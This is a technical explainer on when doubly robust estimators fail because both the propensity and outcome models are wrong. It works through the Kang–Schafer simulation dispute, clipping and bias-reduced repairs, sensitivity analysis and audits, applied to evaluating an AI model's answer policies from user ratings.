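Double robustness requires at least one of the two models to be correct, but in the example with answer styles A and B, both of the developer's models are wrong. On hard prompts, the outcome model predicts 90% approval for B when the true rate is 30%, and the propensity model assigns B a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3.

When DR uses both wrong models, the outcome model's predictions add up to 900 likes in 1,000 prompts. The 150 B answers to hard prompts received 90 fewer likes than the 135 the outcome model predicted. The true propensity would scale that shortfall up to 300, but the wrong one scales it up to 900. Subtracting 900 from 900 gives a DR estimate of 0.0. The true value is 0.6, and the direct method and IPW each estimate 0.9.

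The bias formula gives the same result. Both models are right on easy prompts, so only the hard half contributes:

$$\text{bias}=\tfrac12\,(0.9-0.3)\Big(1-\frac{0.3}{0.1}\Big)=\tfrac12\times0.6\times(-2)=-0.6 .$$

The propensity error doubles the outcome model's error and reverses its sign. DR is worse than the direct method whenever the fitted propensity is less than half the true one where the outcome model is wrong. A fitted propensity of 0.2 would have given an estimate of 0.45, which is closer to the truth than the direct method's 0.9. A fitted propensity of 0.6, an overestimate, would have given 0.75.

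The direct method and IPW both return 0.9, which is 0.3 too high. The direct method predicts too many likes on hard prompts, and IPW gives too much weight to the few real likes on those prompts. The two estimates match by coincidence, but a developer might have trusted them because they came from methods with different models. If both models were correct, the estimates would differ only by noise, so a large difference means that something is wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that either estimate is right.

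The errors can also cancel. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.6 on easy prompts and 0.9 on hard ones, and the fitted propensities are 0.4 and 0.2. All four numbers are wrong. The average DR contribution is then 1.2 for easy prompts, which is 0.3 too high, and 0.0 for hard prompts, which is 0.3 too low. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, the estimate equals the true value of 0.6. The cancellation depends on this mix. If 70% of the prompts were easy, the estimate would be 0.84 and the true value 0.72.

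### Kang and Schafer's simulation

Anyone can invent two bad models that give a bad answer. Kang and Schafer asked what happens with two wrong models that an analyst would have little reason to doubt. Their simulation loosely imitates a study of dieting and body mass among high-school students. Each case has four independent standard normal features, $z_1$ to $z_4$, which determine the outcome $y$ and the probability $e$ of observing it:

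$$y=210+27.4\,z_1+13.7\,(z_2+z_3+z_4)+\varepsilon,$$

$$\log\frac{e}{1-e}=-z_1+0.5\,z_2-0.25\,z_3-0.1\,z_4,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Half the outcomes are missing. The recorded ones average 200 and the missing ones 220, so the true mean is 210.

The analyst never sees the $z$'s, only four distorted versions of them:

$$x_1=e^{z_1/2},\quad x_2=\frac{z_2}{1+e^{z_1}}+10,\quad x_3=\Big(\frac{z_1z_3}{25}+0.6\Big)^3,\quad x_4=(z_2+z_4+20)^2 .$$

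A natural choice is a linear regression of $y$ on the $x$'s and a logistic regression for the propensity. Both models are wrong, but standard checks give little indication of it. In one sample of 200 cases, the linear regression explained 81% of the variance in the recorded outcomes, and its residuals showed little sign of misspecification. A standard check of the logistic model's form also found no significant problem. Each model's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

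The table gives the errors over 1,000 simulated samples when both models were wrong. A few samples with very large errors can dominate the typical error, but they hardly affect the median error.

| Method | Typical error, 200 cases | Typical error, 1,000 cases | Median error, 200 cases | Median error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method (plain regression) | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
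| IPW, self-normalised | 8.35 | 12.10 | 3.32 | 2.80 |
| Standard DR | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |
| DR through a weighted regression | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.74 | 2.98 |
| Regression with five propensity groups | 3.51 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 1.56 |

The weighted regression fits the outcome model with weights of $1/\hat e$ and averages its predictions. The last method adds indicators for five levels of the fitted propensity to the outcome regression. Both were far more accurate than the standard formula but less accurate than plain regression. The version that Bang and Robins tested, with $1/\hat e$ as an extra predictor, had a typical error above 100,000.

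Bang and Robins had recommended DR for routine use, arguing that its bias is small if either model is nearly correct. The bias formula shows that, for the propensity model, "nearly correct" must mean that the ratio $e/\hat e$ is close to 1 wherever the outcome model is wrong, which a correlation of 0.9 does not ensure.

### Why more data made it worse

The true log-odds of observing an outcome are linear in $z_1$, so for large $z_1$ the correct weight grows like $e^{z_1}$. The fitted log-odds are linear in $x_1=e^{z_1/2}$, so the fitted weight grows roughly like

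$$\exp\big(c\,e^{z_1/2}\big)$$

for some positive $c$. This grows so fast that the weight has no finite average when $z_1$ is normally distributed. The estimate therefore has no fixed value to settle on as the sample grows. A larger sample mainly brings more chances to draw a case with an enormous weight.

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation and found cases whose fitted weights were far too large. In one sample of 1,000, a single case had a correct weight of 38.7 and a fitted weight of 17,068. Because the estimate averages over 1,000 cases, each unit of the outcome model's error on that case moved the estimate by about 17 units. The DR estimate for that sample was −2,213. Clipping the weight would have prevented this, but it would have added bias that depends on the outcome model.

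They attribute the larger error at 1,000 cases to two samples like this one, but those samples explain only part of it. Removing them lowered the variance of the DR estimate from 6,854 to 890, which is still far above the variance of 146 at 200 cases. The median error in Kang and Schafer's table also rose between 200 and 1,000 cases, and two samples out of 1,000 can hardly affect a median. The exact figure of 157 is unreliable, however, because 1,000 samples are too few to measure the spread of such a skewed estimate. The typical error in the repeated simulation was 84.

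### The replies

Robins and colleagues argued that luck or cherry-picking had produced a setting ideal for plain regression. To show this, they kept every equation and reversed which outcomes were missing, so that the analyst saw $y$ only for the cases where it had been hidden before. These are the typical errors with both models wrong:

| Method | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method (plain regression) | 5.7 | 5.2 |
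| IPW, not normalised | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Standard DR | 4.5 | 3.4 |

In the reversed simulation, every DR estimator tested beat regression at both sample sizes. But with 1,000 cases, the simplest form of IPW beat them all, so this simulation doesn't show that DR is the safest choice either.

They also pointed out that plain regression is itself a doubly robust estimator, with an unusual propensity model in which $1/\hat e$ is a linear function of the features. Least squares with an intercept makes the errors on the recorded cases sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by any feature. The weighted errors in the DR correction therefore also sum to zero, and the DR estimate equals the regression estimate. Nobody would choose this propensity model, because it allows probabilities above 1 or below 0. But since regression is a DR estimator, the simulation compared DR estimators with different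 wrong propensity models, and does not show that an analyst should ignore propensities.

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) pointed out in *Comment* that where outcomes are rarely observed, weighting has few cases to work with and regression has to extrapolate. Under Kang and Schafer's equations, weighting does badly there and extrapolation does little harm, but one could as easily write equations that produce the opposite result.

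In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied cherry-picking. They said they had fixed the main features of the simulation in advance to match the dieting study, and had expected DR to perform best. They also showed that the regression had not been nearly right. Its predictions were too low in the middle of the range and too high at both ends, and these errors mostly cancelled among the missing cases. The missing outcomes were on average 1.68 higher than predicted, and since half the outcomes were missing, the estimate was 0.84 too low. In the reversed simulation, the predictions for the missing cases were too high across the whole range, so the errors did not cancel.

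The exchange showed that double robustness does not determine which method does better when both models are wrong. With the same equations and distorted features, regression did better when one half of the outcomes was missing, and DR did better when the other half was. The exchange also showed that the standard correction is fragile when some fitted propensities are tiny, which neither side disputed. Kang and Schafer said they would not recommend using regression uncritically, and Robins and colleagues said that no single estimator is adequate when the weights vary greatly.

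They still disagreed about how to use the propensities. Kang and Schafer preferred using them to find and fix faults in the outcome model. In the reversed simulation, the problem was visible in a plot of the regression's errors against the fitted propensity. Adding a flexible function of the propensity to the regression reduced the typical error with 1,000 cases from 5.2 to 2.8. Robins and colleagues doubted that an analyst could usually tell from the data which situation applied. Both may be right, because a fault that is easy to see in one simulation can be impossible to see in a log with few cases where it matters.

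### When DR is less biased than IPW

Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model Misspecification and Bias for Inverse Probability Weighting and Doubly Robust Estimators*, replaced simulation with algebra. They assume that each wrong model settles on some fixed function as the data grow, and that the fitted propensities stay away from 0 and 1. (Kang and Schafer's don't, so this theory doesn't cover their disaster.) For a policy that always takes one action, write

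$$a=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac e{\hat e}-1\Big)m\Big],\qquad b=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac e{\hat e}-1\Big)\hat m\Big].$$

The bias of IPW is $a$ and the bias of DR is $a-b$. DR is therefore less biased than IPW exactly when $b$ has the same sign as $a$ and $|b| < 2|a|$.

IPW is the DR estimator with an outcome model that predicts zero everywhere. DR therefore has less bias than IPW if its outcome model is more accurate than predicting zero where the propensities are wrong. In the prompt example, $a$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.9, so DR does not meet this condition. It would meet the condition if the outcome model predicted anything between 0 and 0.6 for hard prompts, where the truth is 0.3.

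Self-normalised IPW is harder to beat. Its bias is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e/\hat e,\,m)}{\mathbb E[e/\hat e]},$$

and $a-b$ must be smaller than this in absolute value. In the example, self-normalising brings the IPW estimate down from 0.9 to 0.45. To have less bias than that, DR would need a prediction for hard prompts between 0.15 and 0.45. If the propensity error is unrelated to the true outcomes, self-normalised IPW has no bias at all, and DR can at best equal it.

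Waernbaum and Pazzagli give an example in which both models use slightly wrong curves and the true effect is 5.94. The biases were −0.16 for IPW, 0.05 for self-normalised IPW and −0.02 for DR. But in one of their three further designs, self-normalised IPW had less bias than DR for the difference between two actions. They conclude that DR will often have less bias when the outcome model is only moderately wrong, but that this isn't guaranteed. An analyst can't check the condition directly, because both $a$ and $b$ depend on the true propensity.

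### Why the two models fail together

Two chances to be right are worth most if the models fail for unrelated reasons. To see this, split the bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E[\hat m-m]\;\mathbb E\Big[1-\frac e{\hat e}\Big]+\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\hat m-m,\;1-\frac e{\hat e}\Big).$$

The product of averages is zero if the weights average 1, which the analyst can check. The bias then equals the covariance, which is zero if the two models' errors are unrelated. The random-number preference model in the DRPO test made unrelated errors more likely, but real models usually share data and features, and the same people often build both.

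A hidden common cause is the clearest case. Suppose the log with styles A and B doesn't record whether a prompt is easy or hard. The assistant used B for 55% of all prompts, and users liked 405 of the 550 B answers, or 73.6%. A propensity model that always predicts 0.55 and an outcome model that always predicts 0.736 fit this log perfectly. All three methods return 0.736, but the true value is still 0.6. Because the weights average 1, the error of 0.136 comes entirely from the covariance between the two models' errors. Both models' predictions are too high on hard prompts and too low on easy ones.

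Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove that this holds generally. Apart from its sign, the bias from a hidden variable equals the average product of the error it causes in the outcome regression and the error it causes in the weights. A strong hidden variable can therefore be harmless if the two errors are uncorrelated. In their example, a normally distributed $U$ sets the size of an action to $U^2$ and adds $U$ to the outcome. $U$ fully determines the action and the part of the outcome not due to the action, but leaving it out causes no bias in their regression because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) applies the same formula when a hidden variable affects both the outcome and whether the outcome is observed. For example, a user's unrecorded mood might affect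 both their opinion and whether they give a rating.

The models can also share inadequate features, as they did in Kang and Schafer's simulation, where the analyst had only the distorted $x$'s for both. For language models, the usual shared feature is a text embedding. Thams and Lundborg (2026), in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*, measured how much an embedding can miss. They had a small language model write a reader's comment and a newsletter summary for each of 3,000 posts, in separate calls, so that only the post could link the two texts. The sentiment scores of the comments and summaries had a correlation of 0.52. Adjusting for everything relevant in the post should have reduced the correlation to zero, but adjusting for an embedding of the post left 0.22 with one encoder and 0.23 with another.

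The remaining correlation is again a product. It equals

$$|\lambda|\sqrt{R_1^2R_2^2},$$

where $R_1^2$ and $R_2^2$ are the shares of the leftover variation in each score that the full post would explain, and $\lambda$ is the correlation between the parts that the embedding missed. Thams and Lundborg found values of $\lambda$ between 0.64 and 0.72. Even the internal states of the model that had written the texts left a correlation of similar size, either because averaging those states lost information or because the regressions needed more data. Their experiment tests for independence and doesn't evaluate a policy, but the same thing would happen if an embedding missed a feature of prompts that affects both the router's choice and the user's rating. The overlap between the missing parts isn't always so strong. In Reddit discussions, the estimates of $\lambda$ were between −0.32 and 0.23.

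Poor overlap causes problems for both models in the same region, where propensities are near zero. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, explains that the outcome model has almost no data there, so the usual checks can't detect even a gross error. Propensity errors also do the most damage there. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the fitted one is 0.001, the weight is ten times too large, and the DR estimate contains nine times the outcome model's error with the sign reversed. A good overall fit is little evidence that the outcome model is accurate in this region. In one of Tan's simulations, which Kang and Schafer discuss in their reply, a linear regression explained about 99% of the variation in the recorded outcomes but was still badly biased for the missing ones.

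After deployment, time can affect both which model answers a question and whether users approve of the answer. Suppose a router sends 20% of questions to a new model in the first half of a log and 60% in the second half, while users grow more demanding and their approval of the new model falls from 80% to 60%. Nuisance models that ignore the date estimate a propensity of 40% and an approval rate of 65%, so DR returns 65%. The true average approval rate over the whole period is 70%, and the current rate is 60%. Adding the date to either nuisance model would give the correct 70%, but the developer has to use recent data to estimate the current rate.

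Finally, a developer may use one language model to predict both ratings and which answers users will rate. Suppose it fails to detect that one answer in ten is confidently wrong. For those answers, it predicts 80% approval when the true rate is 30%, and a 1% chance of a rating when users actually rate 3% of them. The direct method then overestimates overall approval by 5 points, and DR underestimates it by 10. These numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism is the same as with a shared embedding. Using a different language model for each task helps only if the two models make errors on different answers.

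### A wrong form or missing information

These failures need different remedies. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, the distorted features still contain all the information about the original ones, as Kang and Schafer intended. We can recover the originals (except in the negligible case $z_1=0$):

$$z_1=2\log x_1,\quad z_2=(x_2-10)(1+x_1^2),\quad z_3=\frac{25\,(x_3^{1/3}-0.6)}{z_1},\quad z_4=\sqrt{x_4}-20-z_2 .$$

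An analyst who knew these formulas could get both models right. Nobody would guess them, but a flexible model with enough data could come close, because only the form of the models is wrong. An embedding that misses something in the text is a similar problem, because the text is still on record and a better representation could recover what was lost.

Better models can't help if the log doesn't record prompt difficulty. In one possible world, half the prompts are hard and the value of always using B is 0.6. In another, all prompts are alike, the assistant picks B 55% of the time, and users like 73.6% of B's answers, so the value is 0.736. If users also like A's answers equally often overall in both worlds, the two logs have the same statistics. No estimator can then distinguish the worlds, so the value is not identified. More data would narrow the confidence interval around 0.736 in both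 worlds, and a test on held-out rows would not detect the problem.

The developer can fix this by recording more information or changing how the data arise. If the assistant had stored the probability of B for each prompt, 0.8 or 0.3, the developer wouldn't need to know the difficulty. IPW would return 0.6, and so would DR, even with an outcome model that predicts 0.736 for everything. Storing probabilities doesn't solve the problem when users choose whether to give a rating, because nobody assigned the probability that they would.

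## Detecting and limiting the damage when both models may be wrong

The example with answer styles A and B is a good test for checks and repairs because we know that the true value of always using style B is 0.6. The DR estimate with both models wrong was 0.0.

### Checking the log

Waernbaum and Pazzagli advise particular care with the propensity model, because its error affects the bias of both IPW and DR estimators. The analyst can therefore start by checking the weights before any capping or normalising.

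In the example, the 400 B answers to easy prompts have a weight of 1.25, the 150 B answers to hard prompts have a weight of 10, and the A answers have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 2,000 over 1,000 prompts, so they average 2 instead of 1. With correct propensities, chance would rarely move the average more than 0.07 from 1, so something is clearly wrong. An average of 1 would be only weak evidence that the propensities are correct, because weights that are too high for some prompts can offset weights that are too low for others.

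The largest weights show how much the estimate depends on a few rows, but their size doesn't reliably show whether they are correct. The weight of 17,068 in the rerun of Kang and Schafer's simulation is easy to notice, but the largest weight here is only 10, which looks ordinary even though it is three times too large. A large weight can also be correct if the logging policy rarely took that action. An action that never appears in the log has no weight to inspect.

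After weighting, the recorded cases should resemble the whole log. Half of all prompts are hard, but hard prompts carry 1,500 of the 2,000 units of weight, or 75%. This check shows where the fault is, as long as the analyst compares the right feature. For example, two sets of prompts can have the same average length but different shares of very long prompts. Comparing only the outcome model's predictions would fail here. The model predicts 0.9 for every B answer, so the average prediction is 0.9 however the weight is divided between easy and hard prompts.

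The outcome model's errors need checking by subgroup on held-out rows. For the 150 B answers to hard prompts, the model predicts 135 likes but the log contains 45, a gap too large to be chance. If the log had only five such answers, it would contain three or more likes about one time in six, and three likes out of five is not significantly below the predicted rate of 90%. The rows with the largest weights deserve the most attention, but they often come from the groups with the fewest answers.

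Finally, the analyst can compare the direct, IPW and DR estimates, which are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0. DR converges to the same number as the direct method if the outcome model is right, and to the same number as IPW if the propensity model is right. So if DR differs from both by more than chance would explain, both models must be wrong. Here each gap is more than nine standard errors. If DR matches one of the other estimates, that doesn't show that either model is right, because errors can cancel.

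A log that doesn't record difficulty can pass every one of these checks, even though all three estimates are then 0.736.

### Capping, normalising and clipping

If the checks expose the problem, the analyst may want to limit the damage without refitting either model. Capping the weights at 5 halves the correction for hard prompts, from −0.9 to −0.45. Dividing the correction by the total weight, 2,000, instead of the number of prompts, 1,000, has the same effect. Either change alone makes the estimate 0.45.

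With a cap of $c$ between 1.25 and 10, the estimate is $0.9-0.09c$. It equals 0.6 at a cap of 3.33, but finding that cap requires the true propensity. An analyst can still try several caps. If the estimate moves from 0.72 at a cap of 2 to 0.18 at a cap of 8, the choice of cap is determining the result.

Testa and colleagues propose a different limit, which they call adaptive correction clipping, or DR+ACC. They begin by splitting the DR estimate into three parts:

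$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{DM}}+\hat V_{\text{IPW}}-\hat C,\qquad \hat C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\hat m(x_i,a_i).$$

The cross term $\hat C$ uses both models. On average, it cancels the IPW estimate when the outcome model is right, leaving the direct method, and cancels the direct method's estimate when the propensities are right, leaving IPW. When both models are wrong, it may not cancel either estimate. In the example, $\hat C$ is 1.8, so the doubly robust estimate is $0.9+0.9-1.8=0$.

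The method restricts $\hat C$ to the range between

$$\min(\hat V_{\text{DM}},\hat V_{\text{IPW}})-\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\max(\hat V_{\text{DM}},\hat V_{\text{IPW}})+\delta,$$

where $\delta\ge0$ is a slack chosen by the analyst. This is equivalent to moving the DR estimate to the nearest point in the same range. With zero slack, the estimate in the example becomes 0.9, because the other two methods agree on that wrong number.

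The default slack is $\sigma_Y\log(n)/n^{1/4}$, where $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $n$ is the number of rows. For 1,000 rows, that is about 1.2 standard deviations. The recorded ratings of B have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the slack is 0.54.

| Repair | Estimate (truth 0.6) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.45 |
| Correction divided by total weight | 0.45 |
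| Cross term clipped, zero slack | 0.90 |
| Cross term clipped, default slack | 0.36 |

All of them reduce the error, but none recovers the truth. Clipping does come with a guarantee that holds for any two models:

$$|\hat V_{\text{ACC}}-V|\le\max\big(|\hat V_{\text{DM}}-V|,\;|\hat V_{\text{IPW}}-V|\big)+\delta.$$

The clipped estimate's error is therefore at most that of the worse of the two simpler estimates, plus the slack. If the direct method and IPW are both reasonable and the slack is small, clipping prevents an estimate of −2,213 for a quantity near 210. The clipped estimate may still be less accurate than the better of the two, and clipping can make a good DR estimate worse. In the earlier case where both models were wrong and their errors cancelled, DR returned the true value of 0.6, while the direct method returned 0.75 and IPW returned 1.125. Clipping with zero slack would change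 the DR estimate from 0.6 to 0.75.

The default slack makes the guarantee weak for yes-or-no ratings. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the slack is 0.61 at 1,000 rows and 0.46 at 10,000, and it falls to 0.05 only at around two billion rows. It shrinks this slowly by design, so that clipping rarely interferes when both models are good and DR is efficient.

### How clipping performed in simulation

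Testa and colleagues tested the method on Kang and Schafer's simulation, where the true mean is 210. The results below are for 1,000 cases with both models wrong.

| Method | Average bias | Typical error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DR | −13.5 | 77.6 | 5.30 |
| IPW, self-normalised | 4.8 | 11.1 | 2.56 |
| Targeted maximum likelihood | −4.7 | 5.3 | 4.38 |
| DR through a weighted regression | −3.0 | 3.3 | 2.95 |
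| Clipped DR, with slack | −1.6 | 2.16 | 1.66 |
| IPW with trimmed propensities | 0.2 | 1.91 | 1.33 |
| Clipped DR, zero slack | −0.9 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| Direct method (plain regression) | −0.8 | 1.68 | 1.18 |

(Targeted maximum likelihood, another doubly robust method, adjusts the outcome model until its weighted errors cancel.) Clipping removed almost all of the damage, but plain regression was slightly better, and IPW with trimmed propensities beat clipped DR with slack. Plain regression is unusually good in this simulation. DR usually falls below both simpler estimates, so clipping with zero slack often returns the regression estimate.

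The simulated version with slack can't have used the recommended default. The outcome's standard deviation is about 36, so the default slack at 1,000 cases is about 44.5. Extending the range 44.5 beyond the simpler estimates would leave most DR estimates unchanged, and the median error would have stayed near 5.3 instead of falling to 1.66. Adding slack changed the average bias by only 0.7, which suggests the simulation used a slack of around one unit. The results are good evidence for clipping with little or no slack, but not for clipping with the default.

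Using little slack increases bias when only the outcome model is wrong. With zero slack and 1,000 cases, the average bias was −0.40, compared with 0.03 for standard DR, although the typical error was slightly lower (1.54 versus 1.64).

Clipping also complicates the confidence interval because, with zero slack, the estimate doesn't follow a normal distribution even when both models are right. Testa and colleagues therefore simulate the three parts of the estimate jointly, clip each simulated cross term and take the interval from the results. With both models wrong and 1,000 cases, these intervals were 5.4 wide and contained the true value 86% of the time, while standard DR's were 55.4 wide and contained it 71% of the time. With slack and only 100 cases, coverage was higher, at 94%, but the intervals were 23.2 wide, the same as standard DR's. The high coverage therefore came partly from using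 intervals wide enough for a much noisier estimate.

### Refitting the models to limit their joint error

Unlike these repairs, which keep the two wrong models, *Bias-Reduced Doubly Robust Estimation* (Vermeulen and Vansteelandt, 2015) changes how the analyst fits them. Maximum likelihood and least squares choose the coefficients that fit the data best, but when a model has the wrong form, those may not be best for the final estimate. The bias-reduced method chooses coefficients at which small changes to either model leave the DR estimate unchanged.

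For a linear outcome model and a logistic propensity model with the same features $x_i$, including a constant, this means solving

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\frac{O_i}{\hat e_i}\Big)x_i=0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^nO_i\,\frac{1-\hat e_i}{\hat e_i}\,(y_i-\hat m_i)\,x_i=0,$$

where $O_i=1$ if the outcome is on record for the action that the target policy always takes. The left-hand equation fits the propensity model so that the weighted recorded cases match the whole log on every feature. The right-hand one is a weighted regression that counts under-represented cases more heavily.

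If the log in the example records difficulty and the analyst includes it as a feature, the equations give propensities of 0.8 and 0.3 and approval rates of 0.9 and 0.3. The DR estimate is then 0.6. Both models are correct in this case, so ordinary fitting would also have worked. An analyst who found the imbalance in the checks could have made the same correction by hand.

*Data-Adaptive Bias-Reduced Doubly Robust Estimation* (Vermeulen and Vansteelandt, 2016) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the square of a feature and the propensity on its cube. Both fitted models use only the feature itself, so neither can represent the true relationship. With 100,000 cases and a true mean of 1, standard DR estimated 0.237 and the bias-reduced version 0.663. In another example, with a true mean of 2, bias reduction improved the estimate only from 2.393 to 2.316.

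Bias-reduced fitting reduces bias only locally. The point where the bias has zero slope can be a saddle point, with a larger bias in some directions and a smaller one in others. *Honest data-adaptive inference for the average treatment effect* (Avagyan and Vansteelandt, 2017) reports results for two badly wrong pairs of models. Bias-reduced fitting cut the bias from 94.6 to 2.3 in one case and from −592 to −9.4 in the other. Other coefficients would have made the bias nearly zero in both cases, but which coefficients do so depends on the true distribution of the data, which the analyst doesn't know. Filling in the missing outcomes with an ordinary regression gave biases of only 0.07 and 0.27, which Avagyan and Vansteelandt attribute partly to luck.

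They also extended the method to many features by adding a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. In a version of Kang and Schafer's simulation with 40 features, 200 cases and both models wrong, the extended method had a typical error of 3.40, compared with 3.51 for DR with ordinary lasso fits, 3.65 for plain regression and 68.59 for standard DR. Most of the improvement over standard DR therefore probably came from the penalty, which keeps the fitted propensities away from zero. In another simulation with both models wrong, the bias-reduced version had a typical error of 0.41, slightly worse than plain regression's 0.38.

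The advantage over ordinary lasso is clearer when only the outcome model is wrong. With 2,000 cases, Avagyan and Vansteelandt's 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, against 52% for DR with ordinary lasso fits. The theory for these intervals assumes that only a few features matter and that at least one model is right. If both are wrong, the interval describes the number the estimator converges to, which may not be the policy's value.

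*Doubly robust causal inference through penalized bias-reduced estimation* (2024) applies the approach to a volunteer sample combined with a designed survey. An AI developer faces a similar problem when combining ratings from users who volunteer them with data from a random sample of all users. The method needs a model of who volunteers as well as one of who receives which treatment, and its estimates can remain biased if all the models are wrong.

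Bias-reduced fitting makes some of the checks useless. Without a penalty, the fitting equations force the weights to average 1 and the features to balance. In the linear case, IPW and DR also give identical estimates, so their agreement isn't evidence that either model is right. The analyst should check balance on features the equations didn't include.

### Using several candidate models

Multiply robust estimators let the analyst enter several propensity models and several outcome models, and they remain consistent if any one of them is right. One version gives the recorded cases weights $\omega_i$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

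$$\sum_{i:\,O_i=1}\omega_i\,\hat e^{\,j}(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat e^{\,j}(x_i),\qquad \sum_{i:\,O_i=1}\omega_i\,\hat m^{k}(x_i)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat m^{k}(x_i)$$

for every candidate propensity model $j$ and outcome model $k$. Among the weights that satisfy these equations, the method picks the ones with the largest product, which keeps them as even as possible. The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes.

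In the example, this recovers the true value from the same two wrong models. The fitted propensities are 0.8 for easy prompts and 0.1 for hard ones, and they average 0.45 over the log. If easy prompts get a share $p$ of the weight, the equation for the propensity model is $0.8p+0.1(1-p)=0.45$, which gives $p=0.5$. The estimate is therefore $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=0.6$.

This works because there are only two kinds of prompt, and the propensity model assigns them different probabilities, even though those probabilities are wrong. With thousands of kinds, balancing a wrong model's predictions would generally not correct the mix of prompts. The guarantee also requires overlap and no hidden common cause. Adding candidate models helps most if they use different information, but adding many can make the weights extreme again because of the extra constraints.

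Adding the fitted propensity to the outcome model as a feature is a simpler way to share information between the models. The blog series *Survey Statistics* raises this option while discussing what Meng calls double-plus robustness, meaning that the estimate is consistent if what the two models leave unexplained is uncorrelated. In the example, the fitted propensity would separate hard prompts from easy ones, and the refitted outcome model would predict 0.9 and 0.3. Entering the propensity as groups or a smooth function is safer than entering its reciprocal, which gave errors above 100,000 in Kang and Schafer's simulation.

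### Bounding the effect of a hidden cause

None of these methods helps if the log doesn't record difficulty. The analyst can then use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much the estimate would change if an unrecorded factor had a given strength.

Suppose the log shows only that the assistant used B for 55% of prompts and users liked 73.6% of those answers. Let $q$ be the share of B answers that users would have liked on the other 45%. Then

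$$V=0.55\times0.736+0.45\,q .$$

Without any assumption about $q$, the value lies between 0.405 and 0.855. If the analyst assumes that $q$ is within 20 percentage points of 73.6%, the range narrows to 0.646–0.826. That range misses the true value of 0.6 because the true $q$ is 43.3%, about 30 points below 73.6%. The range accounts only for the hidden factor, so the analyst must also allow for sampling error at both ends.

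Working backwards from the decision is often easier. If the company would adopt B only for a value above 0.65, the hidden factor would have to make $q$ at least 19 points lower than 73.6% to change the decision. People who know the product can judge whether a gap of that size is plausible.

Another approach assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects the choice of action. Overall, the odds of using B are 55 to 45. If the factor can at most double or halve those odds for any prompt, the correct weight for each B answer lies between 1.41 and 2.64. The weights must still add up to 1,000, the number of prompts. Within these limits, the value ranges from 0.62, when the disliked answers get the highest weights, to 0.80, when they get the lowest. If the factor can triple the odds or cut them to a third, the range widens to 0.52 to 0.82. When the log has many features, the analyst can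 apply the same limit around fitted propensities.

Choosing the limit is the hard part. One guide is to remove a recorded feature that clearly matters, such as topic, and see how much the estimate changes. A hidden factor of similar strength might change it by a similar amount, but we can't rule out a stronger one from the log.

### Randomising some traffic and rating new outputs

New data can settle questions that can't be settled from the log. Suppose the company randomly selects 5% of its traffic and assigns each of those prompts to A or B by coin toss. Out of 10,000 prompts, about 250 would go to B this way. If all of those answers are rated, their average rating estimates B's value with a standard error of about 0.03, even if nobody recorded difficulty and every model is wrong.

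The random slice also improves the rest of the log, since every prompt now has at least a 2.5% chance of getting each style and no correct weight can exceed 40. But some users get an answer the assistant wouldn't otherwise have chosen. The company should therefore exclude prompts where a bad choice could do serious harm, although the results then won't cover those prompts.

Randomising actions doesn't make users leave ratings. At the 0.6% rating rate of Google's coding assistant, 250 answers would yield one or two ratings. The company would need to ask for ratings, or pay people to give them, and follow up until nearly all the chosen answers are rated.

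If the company can run the target policy without showing its answers to users, it can pay people to rate the answers to a random sample of recent prompts instead of testing on live traffic. Suppose raters like 60 out of 100 B answers. The standard error is about 0.05, and the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.70. One hundred ratings are enough to reject the DR estimate of 0.0, the estimate of 0.9 from the direct method and IPW, and the repaired estimates of 0.36 and 0.45. If the company knows which prompts are hard, rating 50 easy and 50 hard ones reduces the standard error to about 0.04.

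An audit of this size would miss a bias of 0.1 in the log-based estimate about half the time. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 750 ratings. The company also shouldn't automatically average the audit with an estimate from a large log, because that estimate's small standard error would give it most of the weight without accounting for its bias. The company can also use the new ratings to test whether an automated judge is right on average about the new policy, as in Causal Judge Evaluation's residual test.

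The random slice of live traffic is the better choice for outcomes that paid raters can't report, such as whether a user returned the next day.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge an evaluation of this kind only if its authors disclose:

- the target policy, the population of prompts, the dates of the log, the outcome and who rated it;
- whether the system recorded the propensities or the analyst fitted them, separately for the choice of action and the decision to rate;
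- how the analyst fitted each nuisance model, and which data, features or language models the two share;
- the number of rated rows, the effective sample size, and the average and largest weights before any repair;
- which of the target policy's likely actions are rare or absent in the log;
- balance after weighting and held-out errors by subgroup, including the groups with the largest weights;
- the direct, IPW and DR estimates side by side, before and after any repair;
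- every cap, slack or penalty, how the analyst chose it, and what happens to the estimate under other reasonable choices;
- how the analyst computed the interval, and which models must be right for it to be valid;
- how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the decision;
- how many policies and estimators the analyst tried before choosing the one reported;
- the size, sampling method, response rate and result of any audit, and whether the analyst fixed the plan before seeing the other estimates.
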